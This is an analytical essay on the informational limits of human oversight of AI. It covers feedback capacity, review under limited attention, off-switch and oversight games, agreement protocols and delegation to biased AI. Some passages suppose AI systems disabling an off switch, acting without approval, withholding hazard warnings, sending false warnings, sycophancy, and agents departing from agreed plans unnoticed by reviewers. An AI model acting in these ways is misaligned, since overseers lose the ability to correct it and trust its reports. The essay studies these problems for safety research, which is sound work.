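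The data processing inequality says that no later step can restore information lost at an earlier one. What she expresses depends on what she wants only through what she judges, so

I(W; F) = I(W; J) − I(W; J | F)

where I(W; J | F) is what her judgement would still reveal about her wants to someone who already had her feedback. That term can't be negative, so her feedback never contains more information about her wants than her judgement does. By the same argument, it never contains more than the step from judgement to feedback lets through.

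The loss can be larger than either limit suggests. Suppose she wants one of two equally likely things, misjudges which 10% of the time, and independently presses the wrong button 10% of the time. Each stage alone passes 0.53 bits. Together they pass only 0.32 bits. The click is wrong 18% of the time rather than 20%, because the two errors occasionally cancel out. To recover the rest of the information, an AI needs new evidence, such as edits she made to earlier reports, because no analysis of the click can supply it.

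### A lower bound on errors

Fano's inequality gives a lower bound on the probability of error when information is limited. Suppose the physician wants one of M equally likely things, her feedback carries I bits about which one, and the AI guesses wrong with probability P.

Someone who has seen the same feedback could find the answer in two steps. She first asks whether the AI's guess is right, which gives her at most 1 bit. If it is wrong, she needs at most log₂ M more bits. The uncertainty left after the feedback is therefore at most 1 + P × log₂ M. It is also equal to log₂ M − I, the original uncertainty minus what the feedback revealed. Combining the two gives

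P ≥ 1 − (I + 1) / log₂ M

Cao multiplies the right-hand side by the smallest loss a wrong guess can cause. With 1,024 equally likely targets, 2 bits of feedback and a loss of 1 for any error, the expected loss is at least 1 − (2 + 1)/10, or 0.7.

How close one can get to this figure depends on the form of the feedback. If the physician names one of the 1,024 targets, and picks the right one 29% of the time and a random wrong one otherwise, her answer carries 2 bits. An AI that follows it is wrong 71% of the time. If she instead presses one of four buttons, always the right one, her answer also carries 2 bits. But each button stands for 256 targets, so the AI has to guess among them and is wrong 99.6% of the time.

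Rearranging the formula gives the capacity needed for a given level of performance. To keep the expected loss at 0.1, the feedback must carry at least 8 bits for 1,024 targets and 17 bits for about a million. Cao concludes that aligning an AI with many different people's values will require feedback with much higher capacity.

### Whether more labels help

The number of labels doesn't appear in the bound, and Cao infers that "adding labels alone cannot cross the bound." This is true in Cao's model, but only because each label concerns a new target. The AI gets one piece of feedback about its current target, and the proofs treat the targets behind the training labels as independent draws. A thousand ratings would then give 2 bits about each of a thousand different targets. The AI might learn from them how this physician uses the form, but all 1,024 possibilities for the next report would still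 be equally likely.

The answer changes if the target stays the same, for instance if she has one lasting preference about how cautious a report should be. Then k answers can carry up to 2k bits, and the bound falls to 1 − (2k + 1)/10:

| Questions about the same target | Lower bound on expected loss | Lowest loss with error-free four-way questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.996 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.984 |
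| 3 | 0.3 | 0.938 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

After five questions the bound is empty. Five well-chosen questions with four possible answers do in fact identify the target, since 4⁵ is 1,024.

Repeated answers add information only if their errors differ. In the example with 10% errors at both stages, suppose the physician forms one judgement about each case and then clicks many times. Her misclicks average out, and the AI learns her judgement exactly, including the 10% of cases where it is wrong. If she reconsiders the case before each click and her mistakes are independent, more labels can bring the AI's error as close to zero as the developers like. Cao's conclusion therefore extends to a fixed target only when people keep making the same misjudgement. Developers could check whether they do by asking the same people similar questions in different forms.

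Cao also uses the same capacity to derive an upper bound on the loss, but the bound rules out little. At 2 bits per label, the capacity term alone allows the expected loss to exceed the training loss by up to 0.83, when the maximum possible loss is 1.

Cao also argues that once an AI has extracted all the useful information from the feedback, more training will make it start to fit the feedback's quirks. If raters tend to like agreement, for example, the AI learns to agree. That would be consistent with sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to tell people what they want to hear. Cao offers this as an interpretation and leaves measuring people's capacity to future work.

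### When the AI makes finer distinctions than the person

Rate-distortion theory gives the minimum number of bits a sender needs if the receiver can tolerate some loss. Reporting a series of coin flips perfectly takes 1 bit per flip. If the receiver may be wrong about 10% of them, 0.53 bits per flip is enough.

Nixon (2026), in *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication*, applies this theory to two agents with unequal memory. Each agent sorts everything that might have happened so far into classes and treats all histories in a class alike. An agent with less memory has fewer classes, so it lumps together histories that the other agent can tell apart. In one small simulated environment, the agent with more memory had 781 classes and the other had 289. If all classes come up equally often, the first agent must send at least

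log₂ 781 − log₂ 289 = 1.43 bits per step

Below that rate, the receiver will sometimes confuse situations that the sender can tell apart. That rate is a worst case. When the simulated agents followed sensible policies instead of acting at random, most of the distinctions rarely came up, and a sharper version of the benchmark was only 0.08 bits per step.

Sending more also doesn't make up for a lack of memory. In RockSample, a standard test problem, the distortion (Nixon's measure of how badly the receiver misses the sender's intent) stayed above 0.73 at rates below the floor. Above the floor, it fell only to 0.52 for a receiver with one memory state, but to 0.17 with two states and 0.11 with three.

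Nixon then treats a person as the agent with less memory. When she says which of two AI answers is better, her comparison carries roughly 1 to 2 bits. The predicted minimum number of comparisons is

(log₂ of the AI's classes − log₂ of the person's classes) / 2 + a term that grows with log(1/ε)

where ε is the distortion that the two can tolerate. If the AI had about a billion classes and the person about a thousand, the first term would be 10. Giving the AI a thousand times as many classes would add only 5 more. Nixon is clear that nobody can yet count these classes for a real person or language model, so the formula predicts how the number grows and not what it is.

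I doubt that the theorem predicts even this. It is about messages from the agent with more memory to the agent with less, while a person who compares answers sends messages the other way. The lower bound in that direction is zero, because an AI that makes all of her distinctions can already identify which of her classes a situation falls into, though not which answer she prefers.

Fano's inequality fits that problem better. If she has one lasting preference out of 1,024 equally likely ones, and each comparison carries at most 1 bit, the AI needs at least eight comparisons to get its error rate down to 10%. Nixon's floor seems more useful for working out how much an AI has to explain to a person who is checking its work.

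### Requisite variety

To keep an AI out of trouble, an overseer needs a suitable response to whatever it does. The cyberneticist Ashby stated a general version of this in the 1950s, called the law of requisite variety. As *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) describes it, a regulator can keep something within bounds only if its responses are as varied as the disturbances it faces. A thermostat that controls only a heater, for example, can't keep a room comfortable in a heatwave.

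Telukunta and colleagues apply the law to companies that supervise many AI agents:

human variety × engineered gain ≥ agent variety

The gain comes from tools that let people handle more problems with the same attention, such as automatic triage, summaries and rules that pass on only exceptional cases. Suppose a team can respond properly to 20 kinds of problem in an hour, and its agents produce 200 kinds in a normal hour and 400 in the busiest one. The team needs a gain of 20, because the condition has to hold in the busiest hour. A gain of 10 would be enough only for a normal hour.

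The required gain also rises as a company adds agents. If problems arise from interactions between agents, the gain depends on the number of pairs, so going from 100 agents (4,950 pairs) to 200 (19,900 pairs) would require about four times the gain. Telukunta and colleagues conclude that the easier a company makes it to deploy agents, the sooner its oversight becomes inadequate.

They also write the law in terms of entropy, requiring the entropy of the oversight system to be at least as large as the mutual information between it and the agents' behaviour. But mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of either variable, so every oversight system passes. Even someone who approves everything without looking passes, because the entropy and the mutual information are both zero. An oversight system can fail the version with the gain, which makes that version more useful, but a company would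 first have to decide what counts as one kind of problem.

A high gain can also hide errors. In the screening case, a physician who reads only the scans the AI flags has 2,132 to read instead of 100,000, a gain of 47. However, this filter is another stage in the chain, and it removes the scans that contain 156 of the 800 cancers. Neither she nor anyone later in the chain can find those cancers by reading the flagged scans more carefully.

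### Do all differences matter?

Telukunta and colleagues argue that unaided human oversight must fail, because the variety of agents' behaviour grows rapidly while a person's stays fixed. One objection is that an overseer needs to distinguish only the differences that matter to her decision. An AI could describe a scan in many ways, but a physician choosing between two options needs to know only whether the probability of cancer is above 2%. Similarly, if it is always safe to stop an agent, one stop button deals with every kind of fault.

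Nixon accepts this point. The model counts every distinction equally, including those that would never change the best action, so its floor may be much too high. Nixon calls counting only the relevant distinctions "the most promising route to practical relevance" but leaves it as an open problem.

The objection is right about how much an overseer has to be told, but it doesn't show that checking is easy. Mutual information measures how much an answer reveals, not how much work it takes to find. "Does this program ever delete customer data?" has a yes-or-no answer, which carries at most 1 bit. But the overseer may have to read 10,000 lines of code to find it, because she can't know in advance which line matters.

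Telukunta and colleagues illustrate the same difficulty with a scenario assembled from several kinds of documented failure. One agent mistakes a harmless login problem for a stolen password and records this in a memory shared with other agents. The other agents start locking accounts, and the staff receive thousands of plausible tickets. The staff need to know only that the first report was wrong, but no individual ticket shows this.

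### Choosing what to notice

If a person can't check everything, she has to choose what to look at. The economist Christopher Sims set out a model of this choice in *Implications of rational inattention* (2003). In its usual form, a person pays for attention by the bit and can learn whatever she likes about the state. She chooses what to notice so as to minimise

expected loss + κ × (bits she takes in about the state)

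where κ is the cost of a bit, in the same units as the loss. The cost stands for time and effort. (The model assumes that she bears the loss herself, whereas a real reviewer may skip checks simply because nobody pays her to do them.)

Suppose a reviewer approves or rejects an AI's outputs, and each wrong decision causes a loss of 1. When her chance of being wrong is e, reducing it a little further costs κ × log₂((1 − e)/e) per unit of error and saves 1. She should stop when the two are equal, which happens at

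e = 1 / (1 + 2^(1/κ))

If each bit of information reduces her payoff by 0.25 and a wrong decision reduces it by 1, she stops checking once her chance of being wrong is about 6%. If a wrong decision reduces it by 2 instead, the exponent doubles and she keeps checking until that chance is 0.4%. The model therefore predicts that she will check much more closely when the stakes are higher.

It also predicts that a reviewer will check a better AI less. Suppose a bit costs 0.25 and the AI is wrong 10% of the time. The reviewer checks closely enough to bring the share of wrong decisions down to 6%. If a new version is wrong only 5% of the time, its error rate is already below 6%, so she approves everything unread. The AI's error rate has halved, but the share of wrong decisions falls only from 6% to 5%.

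To see what happens when AI output grows and attention doesn't, suppose the AI is wrong 10% of the time and the reviewer can take in 100 useful bits a day. Judging an output without error takes 0.47 bits, so she can handle about 213 outputs perfectly. Beyond that, if all outputs look equally risky, the best she can do is spread her attention evenly:

| Outputs per day | Bits available for each | Wrong decisions if she approves everything | Wrong decisions with her review |
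|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.5 | 20 | 0 |
| 400 | 0.25 | 40 | 14 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 100 | 71 |
| 4,000 | 0.025 | 400 | 369 |

Her review prevents at most about 32 wrong decisions a day, however much the AI produces. Real outputs differ in risk, so she could do better by focusing on the riskiest ones, if she can recognise them quickly.

### How developers review software agents

Dhanorkar and colleagues spoke to 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at the researchers' own company. The developers rarely watched agents work and mostly checked the finished code. Several found this hard because there was so much code, they hadn't written it, and they had to review it again whenever the agent fixed something. The researchers identified four shortcuts, and the last column of the table gives an example of what each could miss.

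| Shortcut | What the developer looks at | What could go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Treating the plan as a record of the work | The plan agreed with the agent | The agent departs from the plan |
| Treating passed tests as proof | Test results | A fault that no test covers |
| Skimming | Summaries, function names, a few files | A fault in code that looks normal |
| Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects | Very little, or code the developer can't judge | A fault that only an expert would see |

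Rational inattention would predict much of this. Developers checked more when more was at stake. One who worked on part of a larger system read and approved every line, while another let agents work freely on demo prototypes. Developers also looked for information that takes less effort to read, such as test results rather than code. Many divided work into small pieces, partly because small changes are easier to review.

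Other findings fit less well. One developer had shipped a feature in Go, a language that was new to them a month earlier. They read every line and thought the code "looked legit." Reading it took time but probably gave them little information about whether it was correct, so time spent is a poor measure of bits received. Another developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. If the agents learned from much the same data, this added confidence is correlation neglect, a mistake an ideal reviewer wouldn't make.

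When a developer doesn't know the subject, each bit of information takes more effort to get, which is a reason to check the code less. But the developer is also less certain that the code is right, which is a reason to check it more. Unless both the effort and the uncertainty are measured, the rational inattention model could explain either behaviour.

Dhanorkar and colleagues themselves explain the shortcuts by bounded rationality, the idea that people with limited time settle for a good enough solution. They didn't set out to test rational inattention, and their interviews can't separate the two explanations because the interviews didn't measure attention or the errors developers missed. The developers also gave their agents fairly small tasks, so the study may understate how hard it is to review the work of an agent that runs for hours.

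An experiment could distinguish rational inattention from habit by telling some reviewers that an agent departs from its plan in one task out of ten. A rationally inattentive reviewer would shift her attention from the plan to the code, at least when the stakes were high, whereas a reviewer following a habit would keep reading the plan.

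## Shared goals with different knowledge

An AI could help a busy reviewer most by bringing her the cases that need her attention. Whether it has a reason to do so depends on its objective. In an assistance game, the person and the AI share an objective, but at the start only the person knows what it is.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and three co-authors, defines a game between a person and an AI. The game starts with a random draw of a number θ, which represents what the person wants and which only she sees. Both players know beforehand how likely each value of θ is. They then act in a shared environment and observe each other's actions. After each step, both receive the same reward, which depends on the situation, their two actions and θ. (A reward is a loss with the sign reversed, so higher is better.) The AI benefits from learning θ, and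 the person benefits from helping it learn, so nobody has to program teaching and learning as separate goals.

A physician who wants her scans sorted by urgency might open an urgent scan that arrived a minute ago instead of an equally urgent one that has waited all day. Either choice suits her work, but only opening the newer scan shows the AI that she doesn't want them sorted by waiting time. As *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out, what the AI can infer from an action depends on the person's whole policy, including what she would have done if she had wanted something else.

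Such games are hard to solve when the person could want many different things. Earlier studies used around ten possible goals or fewer, according to *AssistanceZero* (2025), whose environment has about 10⁴⁰⁰.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues reduce the problem to a single decision. A robot is considering an action that is worth U to a person. The person knows U, but the robot knows only how likely each possible value is. The robot can act at once, which yields U, switch itself off, which yields 0, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

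A rational person allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Compared with acting at once, waiting avoids all the harm. Compared with switching off, it keeps all the benefit. The robot's gain over its best alternative is therefore the smaller of two numbers:

gain from waiting = min{P(U > 0) × average benefit, P(U < 0) × average harm}

The gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of U. This gain is again the value of information, with the person's veto as the signal.

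Suppose an AI manages a physician's calendar and considers cancelling her afternoon clinic so that she can attend an urgent meeting. Cancelling is worth +10 if she would want it and −10 if she wouldn't, and the AI thinks there is a 70% chance that she would. Cancelling immediately is worth 4 on average, switching itself off is worth 0, and waiting for her to decide is worth 7. Waiting is worth 3 more than cancelling immediately because it avoids a 30% chance of losing 10.

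### When the veto loses its value

Now suppose the physician sometimes gives the wrong answer, with probability e whichever answer is right. If the AI puts the chance that she would want the cancellation at p, and p is at least one half, waiting yields 10p − 10e and acting yields 20p − 10. The difference is

gain from waiting = 10 × (1 − p − e)

The veto helps only if she makes mistakes less often than the AI expects to make them by acting without her.

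| AI's confidence (p) | She never errs | She errs 5% of the time | She errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | +3 | +2.5 | +1 |
| 90% | +1 | +0.5 | −1 |
| 99% | +0.1 | −0.4 | −1.9 |
| 100% | 0 | −0.5 | −2 |

An AI that is certain about the value of its action gains nothing by deferring to a physician who never makes mistakes, and does worse by deferring to one who does. Sometimes an AI shouldn't defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where the car shouldn't let the child switch it off.

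But p is the AI's own estimate, and it may be wrong. Suppose the AI is 99% confident in cases where the physician would approve only 70% of the time, and she errs 5% of the time. The AI calculates that waiting for her lowers the expected payoff by 0.4, so it goes ahead, when waiting would in fact have raised the expected payoff by 2.5.

Real people also tend to make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with an error rate that falls as U moves away from zero. They describe the robot's belief about U as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and find that

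gain from waiting = σ² × (how strongly her approval responds to U) − |μ| × P(she overrules the robot's best guess)

The subtracted part is what the robot would lose if the same number of interruptions came at random. If a person interrupts 10% of actions regardless of their value, and the average action is worth 4, her approval is independent of U, and the robot loses an average of 0.4 per action by waiting for her.

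Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that a robot made more uncertain than its evidence warrants would wait more readily but be less useful, and that the loss of usefulness grows when the robot has more actions to choose from. They recommend that designers represent the robot's uncertainty accurately instead of exaggerating it to make the robot wait.

The result also requires that asking not lower the payoff. If each interruption of the physician lowers it by 1, an AI that is 95% confident shouldn't ask even a perfect physician, because her veto raises the expected payoff by only 0.5. The veto must also be the AI's only source of information about U. If the AI could learn what she wants another way, it might do best to disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself.

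### When each side sees different facts

The person in the off-switch game knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, a person wants an AI to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The AI has code written for one of the versions, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code gives a payoff of 0.

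| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Her computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Her computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the AI always waits for approval. A person with version 1.0 expects −1 on average and refuses, while a person with version 2.0 expects +2 and agrees. The pair's average payoff is 1.

The person and the AI can do better if the AI runs the older code without asking and asks for approval only when it has the newer code. When it asks, she then knows it has the newer code. She agrees if she has version 2.0 and refuses if she has 1.0, and the average payoff rises to 1.75. So even when the person is perfectly rational and the AI shares her goal, it can be best for the AI to sometimes act without asking her.

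The bypass is useful only because it lets the AI send one bit that it can't send any other way. If the AI could report which code it has, it could wait every time, and the average payoff would be 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that an AI can always leave the decision to the person if it can communicate everything it has observed, or if it knows nothing she doesn't know. If instead she can communicate everything she has observed to the AI, or knows nothing it doesn't know, the AI never needs to wait for her.

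Between these extremes, giving the person more information can make the AI wait less. In a variation with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, a person who sees only the first digit of her version number does best with an AI that always waits, and the average payoff is 1. If she sees the whole number, the AI should wait for only one of its two types of code, and the payoff is 1.33. Reserving requests for that type lets her know which type a request refers to, and she now knows enough to use that information. Giving the AI more messages to choose from can also make it wait less. Garber and colleagues construct cases in which one extra message takes the AI from always waiting to almost never waiting.

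This does no harm in the model, because more information never lowers a well-coordinated pair's payoff. A designer may still want an AI to wait in case its objective is wrong, but would have to accept a lower payoff. How often an AI waits for approval is a poor measure of how well the pair works.

All of this assumes that the person draws the right conclusion from the AI's choice to wait. If she ignores that choice, giving her more information can lower the payoff.

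### The warehouse robot

In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, Tong (2026) analyzes what can be lost by ignoring a request. A warehouse operator with no background in robotics supervises a robot arm, which proposes to fetch an item from a top shelf at high speed. The robot's sensors show whether the rack is sound or a bracket has partly collapsed, which the operator can't see from the floor. But only she knows how much she values each outcome.

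| Outcome | Value to her | Sound rack | Collapsed bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack topples and blocks the aisle | −1,000 | 0% | 70% |
| Item falls | −700 | 0% | 20% |
| Normal pick | 0 | 5% | 10% |
| 30% faster pick | +500 | 80% | 0% |
| Faster pick, slightly misaligned | +200 | 15% | 0% |
| Average value | | +430 | −840 |

The robot can go ahead or ask for a review, which reduces the payoff by 100. If it asks, the operator can let it continue or stop it. Stopping yields 0 and adds no further reduction.

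The operator believes that 30% of such proposals are hazardous, so she expects 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840, or +49, and wouldn't intervene unless she put the chance of a hazard above 430/1,270, or about 34%. If she treats a request for review as routine, her estimate stays at 30% and she approves. A robot that anticipates this skips the request, which saves the 100, and goes ahead. When the bracket has collapsed, the pair loses 840 on average, even though the robot knew about the danger and the operator would have stopped it if she had known too.

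Now suppose both understand a request to mean that the rack is hazardous. The robot still doesn't know the operator's priorities. It sees a 50% chance that she is like the operator above, and a 50% chance that she would want the item fetched even so. (Tong doesn't describe such a person for the warehouse. In a second example, about a coding agent, she might be a chief executive who cares more about speed than about reliability.) Out of 1,000 retrievals:

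- 700 are safe, and the robot doesn't ask.
- 300 are hazardous, and asking about them costs 30,000.
- In 150 of these 300, the operator stops the robot, which avoids a loss of 126,000.
- In the other 150, she lets it continue.

The net gain is 96,000, or 96 per retrieval, calculated as 0.30 × (0.5 × 840 − 100). This figure averages over both kinds of operator. For an operator who wants hazardous retrievals stopped, the expected payoff rises from 49 to 271.

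Asking about a hazard is worthwhile whenever the chance that the operator would want to stop is above 100/840, or about 12%. This threshold doesn't depend on how common hazards are, because the operator learns of the hazard from the request. If only 1% of retrievals were hazardous, the robot should still ask about each of them, though the average gain would fall to 3.2.

### What makes a request credible

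Only the meaning of the request changes between the loss and the gain; the robot's sensors and the operator's judgement stay the same. Both habits are equilibria. If the operator ignores requests, the robot does better not to send them, and if the robot never sends any, the operator has no chance to learn what they mean. Neither can escape this alone in a single round. Tong suggests designing the interface so that requests are credible, or so rare that they are informative.

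A request stays credible only if the robot is selective. The following calculation extends Tong's example to a robot that also asks about a share f of its safe retrievals. The operator can't tell these requests from real warnings. Each one costs 100, and half of the time it also leads her to stop a retrieval worth 430. The average gain is then

96 − 0.7 × f × (0.5 × 430 + 100) = 96 − 220.5 × f

The gain is 74 if the robot asks about 10% of safe retrievals, and it falls to zero at about 44%. At that rate, a request still means a 50% chance of a hazard, well above the 34% at which the operator wants to stop. She would keep responding until the robot asked about 84% of its safe retrievals. Responding to each request may therefore be sensible even if the requests as a whole do more harm than good.

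Tong also considers repeated retrievals from a rack that stays either sound or hazardous throughout. An operator who ignores requests can still learn from the outcomes. If the bracket has collapsed, 90% of retrievals end in an accident that a sound rack never causes, so she usually knows after one attempt, at an average loss of 840. She learns more slowly when the outcomes are ambiguous. Suppose accidents follow 20% of hazardous retrievals and 10% of safe ones, and her threshold for intervening is still 34%. Tong's formula divides the distance between her current belief and the threshold, measured in log odds, by the average evidence from one retrieval. With an allowance for overshooting the threshold, this gives an average of 4 to 20 retrievals before she would intervene.

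The robot can speed this up by asking even when it expects her to approve this time. It loses 100 by asking, and the hazardous retrieval goes ahead. But if she later recognises that the robot asks only about hazards, she will stop the next one. Asking this way is better than never asking if the chance that she would want to stop exceeds 12% divided by γ, where γ is the weight of the next round relative to the current one. With γ at 0.9, the threshold is about 13%. Tong leaves open how best to combine asking with learning from accidents.

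Repetition may build less trust in the warnings themselves. When the operator stops a retrieval, she doesn't find out whether the warning was justified. A warehouse could check by inspecting some of the racks the robot warned about.

Tong offers proofs and worked examples but no experiment. The 12% threshold holds for two kinds of rack and two kinds of operator, assuming the rack's state is unrelated to the operator's priorities. Tong also assumes that the robot reads the rack perfectly. If its sensors missed a third of the hazards, the gain would fall from 96 to 64. The most important assumption is that the robot shares the operator's reward. A robot that valued speed for its own sake could withhold news of a collapsed bracket, and one that did better by avoiding difficult racks could exploit her trust with false warnings.

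### From one warning to a conversation

A request for review carries at most one bit. The two sides could instead share their estimates of how likely something is and revise them until they match. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that rational people can't "agree to disagree". Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* gives the theorem's conditions: if honest Bayesians with the same prior have common knowledge of each other's opinions, those opinions must be equal. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's opinion, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

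A disagreement is itself evidence. If a physician puts the chance of disease at 60% and an AI puts it at 20%, each learns that the other has seen something different and must take that into account before keeping the same estimate.

Aumann's theorem describes the end of the conversation but doesn't limit its length. Aaronson showed that two such parties need to exchange only on the order of 1/ε² bits to bring their estimates within ε of each other with high probability, however much each knows. But both must start from the same correct prior and apply Bayes' rule perfectly to everything they hear, which no physician can do.

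*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces the assumption of perfect reasoning with a condition that can be tested on past cases. For each patient, the AI gives a probability of illness and the physician replies with hers. They take turns until two successive numbers differ by no more than ε, and later they learn whether the patient was ill. The physician is "conversation calibrated" if her number is right on average for every combination of the AI's latest number and her reply. For example, of the patients for whom the AI gave 20% and she replied 60%, 60% should turn out to be ill. The same condition applies to the AI when it answers her.

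The earlier example of 40 patients, in which averaging two calibrated estimates did worse than either party alone, shows what this adds. If the physician is conversation calibrated, the first two rounds look like this:

| Patients | Her estimate before hearing the AI | Round 1: AI's estimate | Round 2: her reply | Actually ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 20% | 60% | 3 |
| 15 | 7% | 20% | 7% | 1 |
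| 5 | 20% | 60% | 60% | 3 |
| 15 | 20% | 7% | 7% | 1 |

For 20 of the patients, she adopts the AI's number and the conversation ends. For the other 20, she keeps her own, and the AI adopts it in its next turn. They end up agreeing on either 60% or 7% for each patient, which classifies 34 patients correctly instead of 33 and reduces the average squared error from 0.133 to 0.107. She can tell from records of similar cases that she should follow the AI's 60%, even without knowing why the AI gave it.

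The limit on the length of the conversation comes from this reduction in error. If a calibrated reply differs from the previous number by more than ε, it reduces the average squared error in those cases by more than ε². The squared error of a probability can't exceed 1, so there can be at most 1/ε² such disagreements in the average case. It follows that no more than a share δ of cases can go on for longer than

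1/(ε² × δ) rounds

Reaching agreement to within 10 percentage points in 90% of cases takes at most 1,000 rounds. This is a worst-case bound, and the example above needed at most three rounds, but the bound is too high to guarantee that a physician with one minute per scan would reach agreement in time.

The parties can also exchange recommended actions, such as "recall" and "send home", which is easier for people than giving numbers. They stop when each considers the other's recommendation to be within ε of the best one. The limit is then 1/(ε × δ) rounds, or 100 for the same values, even if the decision depends on many possible outcomes.

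Collina and colleagues provide an algorithm that makes any predictive model meet the AI's half of the condition, at least approximately. The person's half remains an assumption, though a much weaker one than assuming perfect rationality, and existing evidence suggests that people often don't meet it. Someone whose replies were calibrated in this way would do at least as well as by copying the AI whenever it was confident, but participants in the fact-checking experiment described earlier were right less often than if they had done so.

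### Agreeing on many objectives

These limits concern how much communication is enough to agree on one question. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, asks how much is necessary when N parties, both people and AI systems, have to agree to within ε on M separate objectives and don't start from the same prior. In the worst case, they need at least on the order of

M × N² × log(1/ε) bits

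This shows how the number of bits needed grows, but not the exact number. If the missing constant were 1, a person and an AI with 100 objectives and an ε of 0.01 would need about 2,700 bits. Halving ε would add only 400 more. Doubling the number of objectives would double the total, and doubling the number of parties would quadruple it. In the published version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi concludes that with enough objectives or parties, neither more computing power nor greater rationality can avoid this overhead.

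The lower bound is consistent with Aaronson's result. For a single question and an ε of 0.01, his figure of 1/ε² is 10,000 bits, far more than the few bits that Nayebi's formula requires.

The bound guarantees only that some sets of objectives are this hard to agree on, so its practical importance depends on whether the objectives are separate. If a physician's 100 preferences about reports all follow from five more basic ones, agreeing on those five could be enough. She may also not need to agree with the AI about objectives that never affect the decisions they share. An AI that serves thousands of people with unrelated wishes is probably closer to the worst case.

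### Why agreement need not mean accuracy

A physician and an AI can agree without learning anything from each other. In the earlier example of the drug and the gene, each puts the chance of a dangerous reaction at 50%. Their estimates match, so the conversation ends immediately, even though they would be certain of the answer if either told the other what it had seen. Exchanging probabilities is efficient because it leaves out the underlying evidence, but in this case they need that evidence to find the answer.

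In *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021) found that if two parties' signals are substitutes, then parties who nearly agree are also close to the estimate they would reach by sharing everything. Signals are substitutes when each adds less if the other is already available.

*Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) assumes a weaker condition. Whenever a model that uses both parties' information predicts better than a constant guess, some model that uses only one party's information must also do so, if only slightly. Under this condition, suitable conversations end in predictions at least as accurate as those of the best model in a chosen class of models that use both parties' information. The drug example does not meet this condition, because neither fact alone predicts anything.

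They also prove, without that condition, that perfect Bayesians who reach agreement are at least as accurate as the best linear formula that uses all their information. This guarantee is useful when pieces of evidence roughly add up, as several independent symptoms might. It also holds in the drug example, but it is useless there because no linear formula does better than 50%.

When the parties exchange only recommendations, they can miss evidence that exchanging probabilities would have revealed. In the earlier example of a rare disease, treatment is justified only if both the physician and the AI flag the patient. When both do, each knows only about its own flag and recommends no treatment, and they stop talking because they agree. If the AI had reported its estimate of 6.5%, a calibrated physician would have combined it with their own flag and replied with 83%.

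Continuing to exchange recommendations is not always practical. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) shows that parties who tell each other which action they expect to be best may need arbitrarily many bits to agree on problems that a short exchange of a different kind would solve. A hospital that asks for a second look only when its physicians and its AI disagree would save time, but it would never recheck the patients whom both had flagged.

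## Delegating to an AI whose goals may differ

Assistance games assume that the person and the AI share a goal. Without that assumption, the person faces what economists call the delegation problem. The agent (the AI) knows more than the principal (the person), but its goal may differ from hers. The more discretion she gives it, the more its knowledge can improve the decision, but the less control she has over the result.

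### Delegating within limits

Suppose an AI can work out each patient's ideal dose of a drug, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 mg. The physician knows this range but not the ideal dose. The loss is the square of the error in mg. The AI's vendor earns more from larger doses, so the AI aims for a dose b mg above the ideal, and the physician knows b.

If she decides herself, her best choice is to give everyone 50 mg, for an expected loss of 833. If the AI decides freely, every dose is b too high and the loss is b². She can also let the AI choose any dose up to a cap. If b is at most 50, the best cap is 100 − b, which gives a loss of b² − b³/75.

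| AI's bias (b) | Physician decides | AI decides freely | AI decides up to the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mg | 833 | 100 | 87 (cap of 90 mg) |
| 30 mg | 833 | 900 | 540 (cap of 70 mg) |
| 50 mg | 833 | 2,500 | 833 (cap of 50 mg) |

With a bias of 30 mg and a cap of 70 mg, patients whose ideal dose is below 40 mg get 30 mg too much. All the others get 70 mg, which is the average ideal dose in that group. Letting the AI choose freely is worse than not delegating once the bias exceeds about 29 mg. The cap helps until the bias reaches 50 mg, when the AI would give everyone 50 mg and she would do just as well deciding herself.

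*Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) studies delegation by a principal who can't pay the agent according to what it decides and can only commit to a set of permitted decisions. It shows that the best set is a single range if the two parties' goals are sufficiently aligned. If the agent's bias changes sharply with the ideal decision, permitting only two decisions can be better.

The physician's commitment to accept the AI's choice matters. When an AI with a bias of 10 mg chooses 60 mg, she can infer that the ideal dose is 50 mg and will be tempted to lower the dose to 50 mg. An AI that anticipated this would choose a higher dose, and her inference would then be wrong.

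### An AI that may be aligned or hostile

The principal may not know the size or even the direction of a new AI's bias. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) analyses an extreme case in which the AI either shares the principal's goal or has the opposite one.

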